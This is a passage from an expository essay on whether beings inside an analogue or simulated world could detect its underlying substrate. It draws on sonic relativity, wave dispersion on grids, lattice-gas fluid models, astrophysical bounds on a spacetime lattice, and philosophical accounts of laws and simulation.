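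This remains a thought experiment. Barceló and Jannes do not examine whether any known material satisfies both assumptions. *On the condensed matter scheme for emergent gravity and interferometry* (2008) calls the contraction real because someone in a laboratory could in principle observe it, but notes that a real system may not meet all the conditions.

### Why each side finds the other slow

In relativity, two observers in relative motion each find that the other's clocks run slow. Todd and Menicucci (2016) show in *Sound clocks and sonic relativity* that the same is true of observers in a medium who can measure only with sound, even if only one of them is moving through the medium.

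Their observers sit along a chain of sound clocks. Each clock has an arm of length 0.5 perpendicular to the direction of motion, and it ticks when a pulse returns from the far end. Neighbouring observers adjust the distance between them until a pulse takes exactly one tick to reach the next clock and return. They believe this distance is also 0.5, but it is 0.4 in a chain moving at 0.6 times the speed of sound. They then synchronise their clocks by assuming that a pulse takes half a tick to reach a neighbour in either direction. A pulse sent backwards takes only 0.2 of a tick because the next clock is moving towards it, so each clock ends up 0.3 of a tick ahead of the one in front of it.

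This chain now passes a clock at rest, which ticks twice in 2 units of time. The chain moves 1.2 units, or three of its spacings, so the resting clock ends up beside a moving clock three places further back. Every moving clock has advanced by 2/1.25 = 1.6 ticks. The clock three places back was already 0.9 ticks ahead, so it now reads 2.5 ticks more than the clock the moving observers read at the start. They conclude that the resting clock ticked twice in 2.5 ticks of their own time, and so is slow by a factor of 1.25. Observers at rest correctly conclude that the moving clocks are slow by the same factor.

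### What the observer is made of

Todd and Menicucci's clocks are made of ordinary matter placed in the medium, so the illusion holds only if observers follow certain rules. For example, they must keep the two arms perpendicular. An observer who folded one arm against the other would see that one was 0.4 long and the other 0.5. If the arms were made of quasi-particles, the observer would see no difference, because an arm would change length as it turned.

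Bilson-Thompson, Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Tachyonic media in analogue models of special relativity*, distinguish three kinds of observer in the same medium:

- observers of ordinary matter, with ordinary clocks and rulers, who can detect the medium;
- observers with sound clocks and ordinary rulers, who keep recalibrating the rulers by sound and cannot detect it;
- observers whose clocks and rulers are quasi-particles, who cannot detect it either.

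Casti's carbon-based creatures can detect the air around them. They perceive only sound, but electrical forces hold their rulers together, so the rulers don't shrink by the sonic factor. With a drum and two long tape measures, the creatures could discover that air exists and which way it is blowing.

Whether a regularity counts as structural depends on the interactions that the agent is made of. The fact that sound has the same speed for everyone is structural if we compare only observers whose bodies depend on sound, but it is an artefact of hardware if we include observers with steel rulers. This artefact is harder to find than the gap that a slow glider detector leaves in its records, because every replacement part the agent can build will shrink in the same way. Cheng and Read (2021) draw a related lesson in *Why Not a Sound Postulate?*, which is that the laws insiders find can have more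 symmetries than the laws of the whole, because insiders have no access to the state of rest that would break the extra symmetries.

### A flash of light

Svozil imagines that the sound creatures discover light, perhaps through sonoluminescence, in which sound makes bubbles in a liquid glow. Light is so much faster than sound that a flash reaches every clock in a chain at practically the same moment. At that moment, the clocks in a chain at rest in the water all show the same time, while in the chain moving at 0.6, each clock is 0.3 of a tick ahead of the one in front. Synchronising clocks by light therefore gives the same result as synchronising them by sound only if the chain is at rest in the water.

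If the moving observers send a flash forward over ten spacings, it arrives at a clock that shows three ticks earlier than the sending clock did at departure. A flash sent straight back still reaches the first clock just after the original departure, so the early arrival doesn't create a time paradox in which an answer could prevent its own question. Bilson-Thompson and colleagues show that this holds for any faster-than-sound signal that has its own state of rest, since a round trip always goes forward in time in that state. Svozil suggests that such a paradox may come from how the creatures constructed their time, and need not prove that fast signals are impossible.

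Other things from outside the medium can also reveal its state of rest. Bilson-Thompson and colleagues summarise a toy model from 2021 in which sound scatters off two kinds of particle. The scattering is the same at every speed of the apparatus if the particles obey sonic relativity, but depends on how the apparatus moves through the medium if they obey Newton's laws.

It seems that the inhabitants would now have to admit that they live in a medium. Bilson-Thompson and colleagues argue that they wouldn't. They write the equation for any wave, as any observer sees it, as a part that fits the observer's own relativity plus a correction that singles out a state of rest. The correction is proportional to

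1 − *c*ₒ²/*c*ₚ²,

where *c*ₒ is the speed on which the observer bases its clocks and *c*ₚ is the wave's own invariant speed. It vanishes for the observer's own signals. For us it appears in the equation for sound, and we say that sound has a medium. For the inhabitants it appears in the equation for light, and they can say that light has one, a "tachyonic medium" (tachyons are hypothetical particles that travel faster than light). Bilson-Thompson and colleagues regard this as a case of Poincaré and Reichenbach's conventionalism about geometry, and conclude that nobody could ever prove the inhabitants wrong.

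Bilson-Thompson and colleagues may be right that the inhabitants cannot prove there is a medium, but the inhabitants could still have good evidence of one. Bilson-Thompson and colleagues admit that particle physics becomes far more cumbersome when built around the speed of sound. They also consider only media at rest relative to one another. Suppose that two inhabited fluids stream past each other. Each population will find that light's state of rest matches that of its own fluid. If the two populations compare results, the natural explanation is that the fluids have states of rest and light has none. The inhabitants can explain this away, as with the odd alloy in Poincaré's heated sphere, but only by accepting a strange coincidence. Even then, they have learned that one state of motion is special, whether they attribute it to the fluid or to light.

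### Very short waves

The inhabitants may be able to find the medium without any outside signal. The equation for sound treats water as continuous, although it consists of molecules about 0.3 nanometres apart. The equation is very accurate for waves much longer than that spacing. For waves not much longer than the spacing, the speed depends on the wavelength, so there is no single speed of sound on which to base a relativity. *Emergent gravity* (2009), which repeats the argument about quasi-particle interferometers, adds that the symmetry can fail at high frequencies.

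Such waves would be hard to make. Sound in water with a wavelength of 1.5 nanometres vibrates about a million million times a second. Quasi-atoms would presumably have to be larger than that wavelength for their sound-like fields to obey the relativistic equations. The inhabitants would therefore need to concentrate energy on a scale far smaller than their building blocks, as particle physicists do. But they would need only sound, so they could start to doubt their relativity without having seen light.

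### Does our own world have a hidden state of rest?

George FitzGerald in 1889 and Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 proposed this contraction to explain why Michelson and Morley had detected no motion through the ether. Many physicists have thought the proposal ad hoc, but Barceló and Jannes find it natural if matter itself depends on the ether. Lorentz had argued that the forces between molecules probably travel through the ether, as electrical forces do. In 1905 Einstein called the ether superfluous because his theory gave the same results without it, but he did not disprove its existence.

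Cheng and Read ask what would have been wrong with basing relativity on sound instead of light. They answer that nothing would have been wrong for people sealed in a laboratory where only sound is available and nothing depends on motion through the air. But we know of sonic booms and other effects that do depend on such motion, whereas nobody has found an effect that depends on motion through a medium for light. Einstein could therefore extend the symmetry of light, but not that of sound, to all fundamental fields, including those that hold an interferometer together.

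The dispute is about whether we resemble the people in the sealed laboratory. Cheng and Read name the physicists Lee Smolin and Julian Barbour and the philosopher Bradley Monton among those who would allow a preferred state of rest at the deepest level. Cheng and Read concede part of the case, because physicists expect to replace our best theory of light with a deeper one, and the current theory's symmetry may mislead us about what lies underneath. Barceló and Jannes also warn against assuming that the symmetries we observe are fundamental, although they deny suggesting that a Newtonian world lies behind ours. Shanahan (2023), in *The Lorentz transformation in a fishbowl*, goes further in defending a medium. He objects that Einstein postulated the principle of relativity without explaining it, and thinks that a theory of particles as waves might explain it.

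Cheng and Read reply that we shouldn't believe in structure that nobody can detect. They add that sonic relativity differs from the theory of light because it holds only in a part of the world. We can look at that part from outside, which is why we suspect a hidden state of rest there. Physicists take the theory of light to hold in the whole universe, which we can't look at from outside.

This difference is weaker than it looks, because the tank's inhabitants would also take their laws to hold throughout the universe, and they have no outside view either. The argument from undetectable structure is stronger. If an ether is undetectable, experiments on motion will come out the same with or without it, so their results give us no reason to believe in it. The analogy is also incomplete on gravity, where it would matter most. Barceló and Jannes point out that no condensed-matter system known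 when they wrote reproduced Einstein's equations for gravity, so anyone who proposes a medium for our spacetime still has to explain why spacetime curves as it does.

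## When does an underlying grid show in the physics above it?

The factor-map proof shows that a substrate is hidden only if it carries out the laws of the world exactly. Suppose a programmer wants a world whose waves travel at the same speed in every direction, but has only a grid of numbers to compute it on. The computed waves will differ slightly from the intended ones, much as sound in water changes speed at wavelengths close to the spacing of the molecules. The inhabitants can detect the grid if they can measure that difference.

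### Waves on a square grid

Take a plane of points in a square pattern with spacing *a*, and let each point hold one number *u*, such as the height of a water surface. The programmer's rule pulls every point towards the average of its four nearest neighbours:

acceleration of *u* = (*c*²/*a*²) × (sum of the four neighbours − 4*u*).

For very long waves this is the ordinary wave equation, with speed *c*. To find the speed of shorter ones, send a wave along the rows and let *k* be 2π divided by its wavelength, so that *ka* is the difference in phase between one point and the next. The neighbours above and below a point have the same height as the point itself and exert no pull. The neighbours ahead and behind together contribute 2*u* cos *ka* − 2*u*, which equals −4*u* sin²(*ka*/2). A point that oscillates with angular frequency ω has the acceleration −ω²*u*, so

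ω = (2*c*/*a*) sin(*ka*/2).

The crests move at the speed ω/*k*. For small *x*, sin *x* is approximately *x* − *x*³/6, which gives

speed along an axis ≈ *c* [1 − (*ka*)²/24].

If the wave travels along a diagonal, each neighbour lies only *a*/√2 ahead or behind, but all four of them pull. The same calculation then gives

speed along a diagonal ≈ *c* [1 − (*ka*)²/48].

| Wavelength | Slowing along an axis | Slowing along a diagonal | Difference between the two |
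|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1 part in 120 |
| 100 cells | 0.016% | 0.008% | 1 part in 12,000 |
| 10,000 cells | 16 parts in a billion | 8 parts in a billion | 8 parts in a billion |

An inhabitant who repeats Michelson and Morley's experiment on this grid will find nothing, however good the instrument is. Its arms are perpendicular, and a quarter turn maps the square grid onto itself, so waves travel at the same speed along both. To reveal the grid, the arms would have to meet at some other angle, ideally 45°. A simpler test is to time two different wavelengths along the same arm. Even if the arm changes length when it turns, as arms made of sound-bound matter do, a single change in length can't compensate for both wavelengths.

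### Why large inhabitants see no grid

The difference between directions falls by a factor of 100 whenever the wavelength grows by a factor of 10. Poundstone's self-reproducing machine in the Game of Life would be about 3 million cells across. If a creature that large lived on this grid and experimented with waves as long as its body, the difference between directions would be less than one part in ten trillion.

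The programmer doesn't have to arrange this. Let *k*ₓ and *k*ᵧ be the components of the wave vector along the rows and columns. The leading term in the formula for ω² is quadratic in them. Because the rule is the same after a quarter turn, they can enter this term only as *k*ₓ² + *k*ᵧ², which by Pythagoras' theorem is *k*² and doesn't depend on direction. Direction first matters in the next term, which contains *k*ₓ⁴ + *k*ᵧ⁴ and an extra factor of *a*².

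Many different grids give the wave equation the same leading term, so a large inhabitant can learn almost nothing about its grid from that equation. This holds for simple waves described by one number at each point, but other kinds of physics can depend on the grid at every scale.

### Two fluids made of hopping particles

One example is a fluid simulated by a *lattice gas*, a cellular automaton in which particles hop between the sites of a grid and collide. Boghosian's *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* describes how physicists tried to build a lattice gas that flows like water.

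Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau proposed the HPP model in the 1970s. Its sites form a square grid, and each site holds up to four particles, at most one for each direction of travel. When exactly two particles meet head-on at a site, they leave at right angles to their old paths. Otherwise, particles pass through one another. Each particle then moves to the next site in its direction, and the cycle repeats.

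Sound travels through this gas at the same speed in every direction, according to *Simulating Three-Dimensional Hydrodynamics on a Cellular-Automata Machine*. But the gas does not flow like water. Boghosian points out that the drag on an obstacle depends on how the obstacle is turned relative to the grid. Making the obstacle bigger does not remove this effect, because the large-scale equations themselves depend on direction.

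In 1986 Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau solved the problem with a triangular grid, on which every site has six neighbours. Stephen Wolfram found the same solution independently. The FHP model has slightly different collisions but otherwise works like HPP, and its large-scale fluid equations have no preferred direction.

The reason is friction, which in a fluid depends on how the velocity varies from place to place. A general description needs a coefficient *c*ᵢⱼₖₗ for each way in which the velocity in direction *l*, varying along directions *j* and *k*, can accelerate the fluid in direction *i*. These coefficients form a *fourth-rank tensor*, which has 2⁴ = 16 entries in two dimensions. They come from the directions of the grid, so any rotation that maps the grid onto itself must leave them unchanged.

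If θ is the angle between the flow and the grid, a fourth-rank tensor lets the friction vary as cos 2θ or cos 4θ, but no faster. A square grid is unchanged by a quarter turn, which reverses the sign of cos 2θ, so it can't produce that pattern. The same turn leaves cos 4θ unchanged, so a square grid can produce that pattern, and HPP does. A triangular grid is unchanged by a turn of 60°, which changes both patterns, so it can produce neither. The slowest variation it allows is cos 6θ, which requires a sixth-rank tensor.

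A triangular grid also makes wave speed depend less on direction. If each point is pulled equally by its six neighbours, the fractional difference in speed between two directions is at most (*ka*)⁴/5760, where *k* is the wavenumber and *a* is the grid spacing. At a wavelength of 100 cells, that is about 3 parts in a billion, compared with 1 part in 12,000 on the square grid.

A two-dimensional grid with six neighbours at each site has only fourth-order symmetry. *Discrete Rotational Symmetry, Moment Isotropy, and High Order Lattice Boltzmann Models* (2007) explains that this suffices for slow flows at constant temperature, but that flows in which heat plays a part require sixth-order symmetry. Inhabitants of a world with only fourth-order symmetry might therefore find no preferred direction in a slow stream but find one in a flow driven by heat. In three dimensions no regular grid has even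 fourth-order symmetry, so programmers start from a four-dimensional grid that does, with 24 directions at each site, and project it down to three.

The FHP grid also has a state of rest, and this one is easy to find. In an ordinary fluid, a stream carries its eddies along at its own speed. Boghosian shows that in the FHP equations, the term describing this motion contains an extra factor that depends on the density. An inhabitant who marked some particles would see the eddies drift at a different speed from the marked particles, unless the fluid was at rest relative to the grid.

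Local conservation laws are not enough to make a discrete system reproduce a continuous one at large scales, because the symmetry of the grid also matters. HPP conserves particles and momentum at every site, but its fluid behaves incorrectly however large the flow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Andrew Ilachinski's remark that very simple discrete versions of local conservation laws can exactly reproduce a continuous system at large scales, but HPP shows that this does not hold in general.

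### Conservation laws nobody intended

HPP also conserves quantities that an ordinary fluid does not. The momentum along a row of the grid is the number of particles moving right minus the number moving left. Hopping does not change it, because particles moving right or left stay in their row and those moving up or down carry no momentum along it. Collisions do not change it either, because they add or remove one right-moving and one left-moving particle together. The momentum along each row is therefore conserved, and by the same argument so is the momentum along each column. A grid of 1000 by 1000 sites whose edges join up has 2,000 such conserved quantities, whereas an ordinary two-dimensional fluid has only the two components of its total momentum.

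Friction in a real fluid slows a fast current by sharing its momentum with slower fluid beside it. In HPP, a wind that blows along the rows passes no momentum to neighbouring rows, so it blows forever. The same wind along a diagonal dies down, according to Boghosian's equations.

Unlike the effect on waves, this effect does not fade as the inhabitants get bigger. An inhabitant too large to resolve single rows can still measure the momentum of a band of a thousand rows, which never changes either. The law is exact and holds everywhere, so an inhabitant would have good reason to count it among the most fundamental laws of its world. The model's designers, who wanted a fluid, saw it as an accident of the grid.

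FHP needs an extra collision rule to remove an accident of this kind. Suppose particles collide only in head-on pairs, and each pair leaves along another of the three lines through the site. These collisions never change the number of particles moving one way along a line minus the number moving the other way. This gives three conserved quantities, one for each line, but momentum in a plane has only two components. FHP therefore also includes collisions in which three particles arrive at 120° to one another and all turn back. These collisions change all three differences but leave the particles' total momentum at zero, so only the two combinations of the differences that make up ordinary momentum are still conserved.

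Other conserved quantities remained in the model but went unnoticed. If the rows of the triangular grid are numbered, a particle moving along its row has no momentum across the rows, and every other particle moves from an even row to an odd one, or the reverse, at each step. The even and odd rows therefore swap their total crosswise momentum at each step, so the difference between the two totals, with its sign reversed at every other step, never changes. Since the grid has rows in three directions, there are three of these *staggered invariants*.

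*Staggered diffusivities in lattice gas cellular automata* (1991) credits Kadanoff, McNamara and Zanetti with discovering these invariants, and says that most lattice gases have them and that they alter the equations of the fluid. A large inhabitant could not see them directly, because the contributions of neighbouring rows cancel in any average. But if a flow contained a substantial amount of one of these invariants, the fluid would move in ways inconsistent with the usual equations, with no visible cause.

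*Lattice Gas Automata for Reactive Systems* says that spurious invariants are common because the models are discrete, and mentions a rule with up to seven of them. Programmers look for these invariants and try to remove them, for example by changing the grid. They can tell that the invariants are spurious because they know which fluid they meant to simulate, but an inhabitant doesn't know this.

### A cosmic-ray test of our own world

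Physicists already calculate the strong nuclear force by replacing a region of space and time a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres) with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would observe if somebody had computed our whole universe this way.

"Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation" assumes a cubic grid and the method of putting matter particles on it that takes the least computation, because early simulations would probably use such a method. This method would slightly change the electron's magnetism. Physicists can determine the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, from that magnetism and also in a way that the grid would hardly affect. The two values agree, so the spacing of such a grid can be at most about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ metres.

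Cosmic rays give a stricter limit. A grid can't carry a wave shorter than two cells. In quantum physics, particles with shorter wavelengths have more energy, so a grid with spacing *b* sets a maximum energy of about ħ*c*/*b*, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The most energetic cosmic rays have about 10¹¹ GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts), so Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. That limit is still about 60 million times the Planck length of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, at which many physicists expect the ordinary idea of space to fail.

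If the spacing were close to this limit, the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays would also have the symmetry of a cube, because a particle's maximum energy would depend on its direction through the grid. By the formula that Beane and colleagues use for particles such as photons, the maximum is 1.8 ħ*c*/*b* along an axis of the grid and 2.6 ħ*c*/*b* along the diagonal of a cube. A much finer grid would leave no such pattern, because protons above a certain energy collide with the microwave radiation that fills space and lose energy before they come near the grid's maximum.

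The bound is uncertain by about a factor of ten. Beane and colleagues put the energy at which these collisions begin at about 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, while *The Search for Technosignatures*, which repeats their proposal, gives 5 × 10¹⁹. Beane and colleagues also apply formulas for elementary particles to protons, which consist of smaller parts, and assume that somebody will learn how to put gravity and the weak nuclear force on a grid.

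### What light from distant sources rules out

Since 2012 astronomers have tested more precisely whether the speed of light depends on its energy. In relativity it depends on neither energy nor direction, because the laws of physics keep the same form under Lorentz transformations, a property called *Lorentz symmetry*.

A long journey makes a tiny difference in speed measurable. In October 2022 the Chinese observatory LHAASO recorded more than 64,000 high-energy photons from a single gamma-ray burst, whose light had travelled for about two billion years. If its most energetic photons, at 7,000 GeV, had been slower by 7 parts in 10¹⁷, they would have arrived about four seconds late. LHAASO found no such delay. *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2025) uses this result to limit the spacing of a possible grid in our world.

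Mlodinow and Brun's grid is a quantum cellular automaton in which a particle of light hops along the three axes of a cubic lattice, one after another. At long wavelengths it follows the usual equations of light. At shorter wavelengths its speed changes in proportion to *ka*, rather than the much smaller (*ka*)². Light is faster in some directions and slower in others, and keeps its normal speed along the axes. They calculate a maximum spacing of 5.8 × 10⁻³⁶ metres, but their average over directions is too large by a factor of √(4π). Correcting it raises the limit to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, just above the Planck length. They acknowledge that a burst might lie in a direction where the effect vanishes, so even the corrected limit is likely rather than strict.

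Mlodinow and Brun also derive a limit from modern versions of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which have found no difference between directions larger than 1 part in 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. This derivation does not work because the experiments compare light bouncing back and forth in two perpendicular resonators. *Michelson-Morley Experiments* (2024) explains that only the average speed over such a round trip can be measured. On Mlodinow and Brun's grid, light that is faster on the way out is slower by the same amount on the way back, so the leading effect cancels.

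The same data set much weaker limits on a three-dimensional version of the simple wave grid described above, in which the slowing is proportional to (*ka*)². The table gives approximate limits for each grid. Those for the simple grid follow from its wave formula. For the arrival times, they assume that light travels along an axis, and for the resonators, they assume a comparison of an axis with a cube's diagonal.

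| Observation | Grid | Maximum spacing in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Light in resonators | simple cubic grid | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Fine-structure constant | cubic grid with the cheapest method for matter | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Most energetic cosmic rays | cubic grid | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Arrival times from the 2022 burst | simple cubic grid | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Arrival times from the 2022 burst | quantum cellular automaton | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |

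The strictest recent limit applies only if energetic light is faster than normal, so it doesn't constrain a simple grid, which makes energetic light slower. Faster photons would decay into an electron and a positron or split into three photons, and none above a certain energy would reach us. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3*, report photons of up to 3.7 million GeV from a double star about 29,000 light years away, with no sign of a cut-off. For deviations that grow with the square of the energy, their limit on the energy scale is about 250,000 times the one from the burst's arrival times.

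*Probes for String-Inspired Foam, Lorentz, and CPT Violations in Astrophysics* (2025) reports 3.1-sigma evidence from gamma-ray bursts against a constant speed of light. Particle physicists usually require five sigma to claim a discovery, and the most energetic photons would also arrive late if their source emitted them later than the others.

### How well could a programmer hide the grid?

A slightly better program removes most of the signal. If the four diagonal neighbours of each point on the wave example's square grid also pull on it, each with a quarter of the strength of a nearest neighbour, the fourth-degree terms no longer depend on direction. At a wavelength of 100 cells, the speeds along an axis and along a diagonal then differ by 1 part in 90 million instead of 1 part in 12,000. Waves still slow down as they get shorter, but further corrections can reduce that too.

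Programmers who calculate nuclear forces routinely make such improvements, and Beane and colleagues concede that only the very earliest simulations of a universe would be likely to lack them. The limit from the fine-structure constant holds only if the simulation lacks them. The limit from cosmic rays is more robust because no correction lets a fixed grid carry waves shorter than two cells, although a programmer could use a finer grid wherever there is a very energetic particle.

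An irregular grid has no axes, so it would leave no cubic pattern in the sky. But irregularities scatter waves, and Mlodinow and Brun warn that such a grid can trap a wave in one place. A programmer would have to keep the scattering low enough for light to cross billions of light years.

Quantum theory may make any grid harder to hide. In a quantum theory with interacting particles, unlike in the wave example, what happens at short wavelengths affects long waves. A grid in space would therefore in general give different kinds of particle different top speeds, even at low energies. Experiments rule out differences of about 1 part in 10²¹ for many pairs of particles, so the programmer would have to adjust many constants with extreme precision. This is a main reason few physicists have taken an underlying grid seriously. Beane and colleagues reply that today's lattice calculations avoid the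 problem because they treat time as a fourth dimension of space, and the symmetry of the four-dimensional grid keeps the top speeds equal. This answer works for the quantities these calculations produce, but the calculations don't run a world forward moment by moment, whereas a simulation with inhabitants presumably would.

Beane and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic that the inhabitants of a simulation could discover that they are in one. They argue that anyone running a simulation with finite resources must use a grid spacing greater than zero, so in principle there is always an effect to find. But the spacing may be too small for any instrument the inhabitants could build to detect, and a program need not store space as a grid of points.

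### Would a grid mean a computer?

Finding the cubic pattern in cosmic rays would show that rotational symmetry is broken, which Beane and colleagues call a solid sign of an underlying grid, though one that could have other explanations. A field that fills space and points in one direction would also break the symmetry. But it would single out one line in the sky, whereas a cubic grid has three equivalent axes, so enough data could distinguish them.

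Data of this kind could not show that anyone had computed the grid. Sound in a crystal of table salt travels at different speeds along the edges of its cubic cells and along their diagonals, even at long wavelengths, because the stiffness of a crystal is a fourth-rank tensor. Nobody takes this as evidence that salt is simulated. Mlodinow and Brun treat their lattice as a possible structure of spacetime, without assuming a programmer. Edward Fredkin's hypothesis, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that our universe is itself a cellular automaton. A cubic pattern in the sky would fit these proposals as well as it would fit a computer simulation.

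## Is a trace of the substrate simply one more law, and what does it say about the outside?

Suppose astronomers found the cubic pattern in cosmic rays that Beane and colleagues proposed looking for. Physicists would measure it, fit an equation to it and teach the equation as a law of nature. It is hard to say what would be wrong with calling it a law.

If a feature of the substrate has no effect on the world that runs on it, the factor-map proof applies and nobody inside can detect the feature. If it does have an effect, it is part of how that world behaves, and careful inhabitants will count it among the laws. Either way, an agent inside can never recognise anything as an artefact of the substrate.

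The definition of an artefact leads to the same difficulty, because it compares realisations of the same laws. If "the same laws" means the exact laws the world follows, then every exact realisation of them gives the same history, so every regularity an inhabitant can record is structural. The slowing of short waves on a square grid is an artefact only by comparison with the smooth wave equation the programmer had in mind, and the inhabitants have never seen a world that obeys it.

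This dilemma concerns only the substrate, not the observer's instruments. An observer in the Game of Life who suspects that a slow glider detector is causing a gap in its records can build a faster one and see whether the gap shrinks.

*The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) draws a stronger conclusion from the case in which nobody can detect the substrate. It argues that if we cannot distinguish reality from a simulation, the two are identical, by Leibniz's principle that things with all their properties in common are the same thing. The hypothesis that we live in a simulation then seems useless unless somebody finds a "bug". But Leibniz's principle covers all the properties a thing has, and the argument considers only those that insiders can check. A laptop and a field of light bulbs can run the same Game of Life history and still be two different machines. If nobody can detect the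 substrate, it follows only that the simulation hypothesis makes no difference to any experiment.

### Law, or law plus correction?

If a trace does show, whether it counts as a law depends on what laws are. The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential answer in *Counterfactuals* (1973). A world's entire history can be truly summarised by many different lists of axioms. Some lists are short because they leave most of the history open, while a list that settles everything may be nearly as long as the history. For Lewis, the laws are the general statements in the list that best combines simplicity with strength.

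The waves on the square grid make a good test. Inhabitants who have only seen long waves will summarise them with the smooth law ω² = *c*²*k*², in which direction plays no part. With better instruments they find a small correction that has the symmetry of a square:

ω² = *c*²*k*² − *c*²*a*²(*k*ₓ⁴ + *k*ᵧ⁴)/12.

On Lewis's account, the law is the programmer's rule, in which four neighbours pull on each point. The inhabitants' new formula looks like a law plus an artefact, since one term is symmetric and large and the other is lopsided and tiny, but it too fails at still shorter wavelengths. They then have to add *c*²*a*⁴(*k*ₓ⁶ + *k*ᵧ⁶)/360, then another term, and so on without end. The programmer's rule produces all these terms from the single length *a*, so it is both simpler and stronger than any formula with a finite number of corrections. The symmetric equation approximates it well for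 long waves.

So in this case "law plus artefact" describes a stage in the inhabitants' research. Anyone who kept describing the grid as a flaw in a smooth world would be showing a preference for smooth worlds. Lewis knew that simplicity depends on vocabulary, so he allowed only axioms stated in terms of natural properties. Otherwise one could make any summary short by inventing a word for it. The inhabitants might argue for a long time about whether cells or smooth waves are the natural vocabulary here.

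A different grid would give the inhabitants evidence. If the programmer had used the improved rule, diagonal neighbours would pull with exactly a quarter of the strength of the nearest ones. A grid rule allows any ratio, and in a crystal the ratio would depend on the chemistry of the atoms, but only a quarter removes the leading difference between directions. Inhabitants who measured 0.2500 would therefore have reason to think that something favours the symmetric equation, either a programmer who wanted it or a deeper law that they have yet to find. Their evidence would be the coincidence, as it was with the odd alloy in Poincaré's heated sphere.

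### Errors that follow the memory

Some traces are irregular. Suppose a stray particle hits the memory of a laptop running Life and flips a bit, so that a cell comes on without the three neighbours it needs. If this happens once in 10¹⁵ updates, the inhabitants may treat it as chance. Lewis later extended his account to laws that assign chances, so "any cell may flip, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per update" could be a law of their world.

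Now suppose that the laptop stores the grid row by row, and that a particle sometimes flips two bits that are adjacent in memory. The inhabitants will notice double errors along rows but never along columns, although Conway's rule treats rows and columns alike. If the grid has a million columns and its edges are not joined, they will also find a few double errors that pair the rightmost cell of one row with the leftmost cell of the next. No influence in Life can travel that far in a single step. The simplest way to describe these errors is to number all the cells in one long line, an order that has no other role in the inhabitants' physics.

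The inhabitants may call this a law, and on Lewis's account they would probably be right. They would also have discovered how the laptop addresses its memory. The dilemma shows that traces of the substrate are not marked as such, but an agent can still learn a good deal about the substrate from a law that makes no sense in terms of the rest of its world. Here it would learn that its world is not closed, because the timing of the errors depends on something outside the grid.

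### True at its own level

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that inhabitants of a simulation need not be wrong about much. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, quotes Chalmers's slogan that "virtual reality is genuine reality". As Eric Schwitzgebel puts it in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, a simulated world still contains desks, brains and dance parties, but they are made of something other than people supposed. On this view, the physics of such a world is true at its own level. Inhabitants of the HPP lattice gas would be right to believe that every row conserves its momentum, and would be wrong only if they added that nothing lies underneath.

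Schwitzgebel is sympathetic but points out that this comfort depends on the simulation being large and stable. A toy simulation might run for two subjective hours, or contain one person in one room, and then most of what its inhabitants believe about the past and future would be false. The same worry makes the distinction between law and artefact matter somewhat in practice. If the programmer replaces HPP's square grid with a triangular one, the momentum of each row will no longer be conserved. Inhabitants who thought its conservation was an artefact will be less surprised than those who thought it was a law. But until the replacement, both groups make the same predictions, and neither can predict when the change will come.

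A simulated world might not contain anyone who could be right or wrong. Chalmers starts from a perfect simulation of a brain, in which a program copies every process that affects how the brain works. Godfrey-Smith doubts that "perfect" has a clear meaning here. A substitute for a neuron will differ from the original in timing, perhaps only by a fraction of a millisecond, and he sees no reason to assume that such differences leave experience unchanged. He suspects that the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen is right that large-scale electrical oscillations in a brain and the firing of its neurons influence each other, so that a neuron that fires a little later may take part in a different pattern. A program could store the oscillations as numbers in memory, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it would then represent them without producing any.

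If Godfrey-Smith is right, a person could learn something about the substrate just by having experiences, because the experiences would show that the person isn't software. This would be unusual evidence, though. An exact simulation of our world would contain a philosopher who writes the same paper for the same stated reasons, and he would be mistaken. Nothing either philosopher could write down or measure would tell them apart.

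### An agent in no particular world

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) proposes that there is no fact for these two philosophers to disagree about. He describes an agent at a given moment by its *self state*, roughly all the information that makes up the agent then. His basic law gives each possible next self state the probability that an ideal method of induction would calculate for it from the present one. The law does not refer to a world. An agent with an orderly past will probably go on having orderly experiences, as if it lived in a world with simple laws, and Müller regards that world as a very good approximation that emerges from the basic law.

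The same self state can occur in an unsimulated world and in an accurate simulation of it, so Müller calls it a category mistake to ask which of the two the agent is "really" in. He makes an exception for simulations into which outside information leaks, for instance because somebody intervenes. The agent's experiences can then follow the combined system of simulation and outside world. The paired errors in the Life world would be a leak of this kind.

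The proof about factor maps supports a modest version of this view, since inhabitants of an isolated simulation can make all their predictions without knowing what runs it. Müller's own version has stranger consequences. Suppose you watch a simulated person, Charlie, and put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The Charlie on your screen is astonished. But Charlie's self state just before the change made a world without such rabbits far more likely, so Müller holds that she will probably go on experiencing that world, and that the astonished person on the screen is somebody else. On his view, turning off an isolated simulation also does no harm to the people in it, because their next experiences never depended on your computer.

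The factor-map proof does not support these claims, because it describes a world only while something runs it and does not cover what happens after the machine stops. Müller reaches his conclusion by treating the first-person law as fundamental, and no outside observer could test whether he is right. He also acknowledges that his current mathematical model cannot represent an agent that forgets, and that it remains to be shown that the theory can produce the phenomena of quantum physics.

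### A computer that takes up no space

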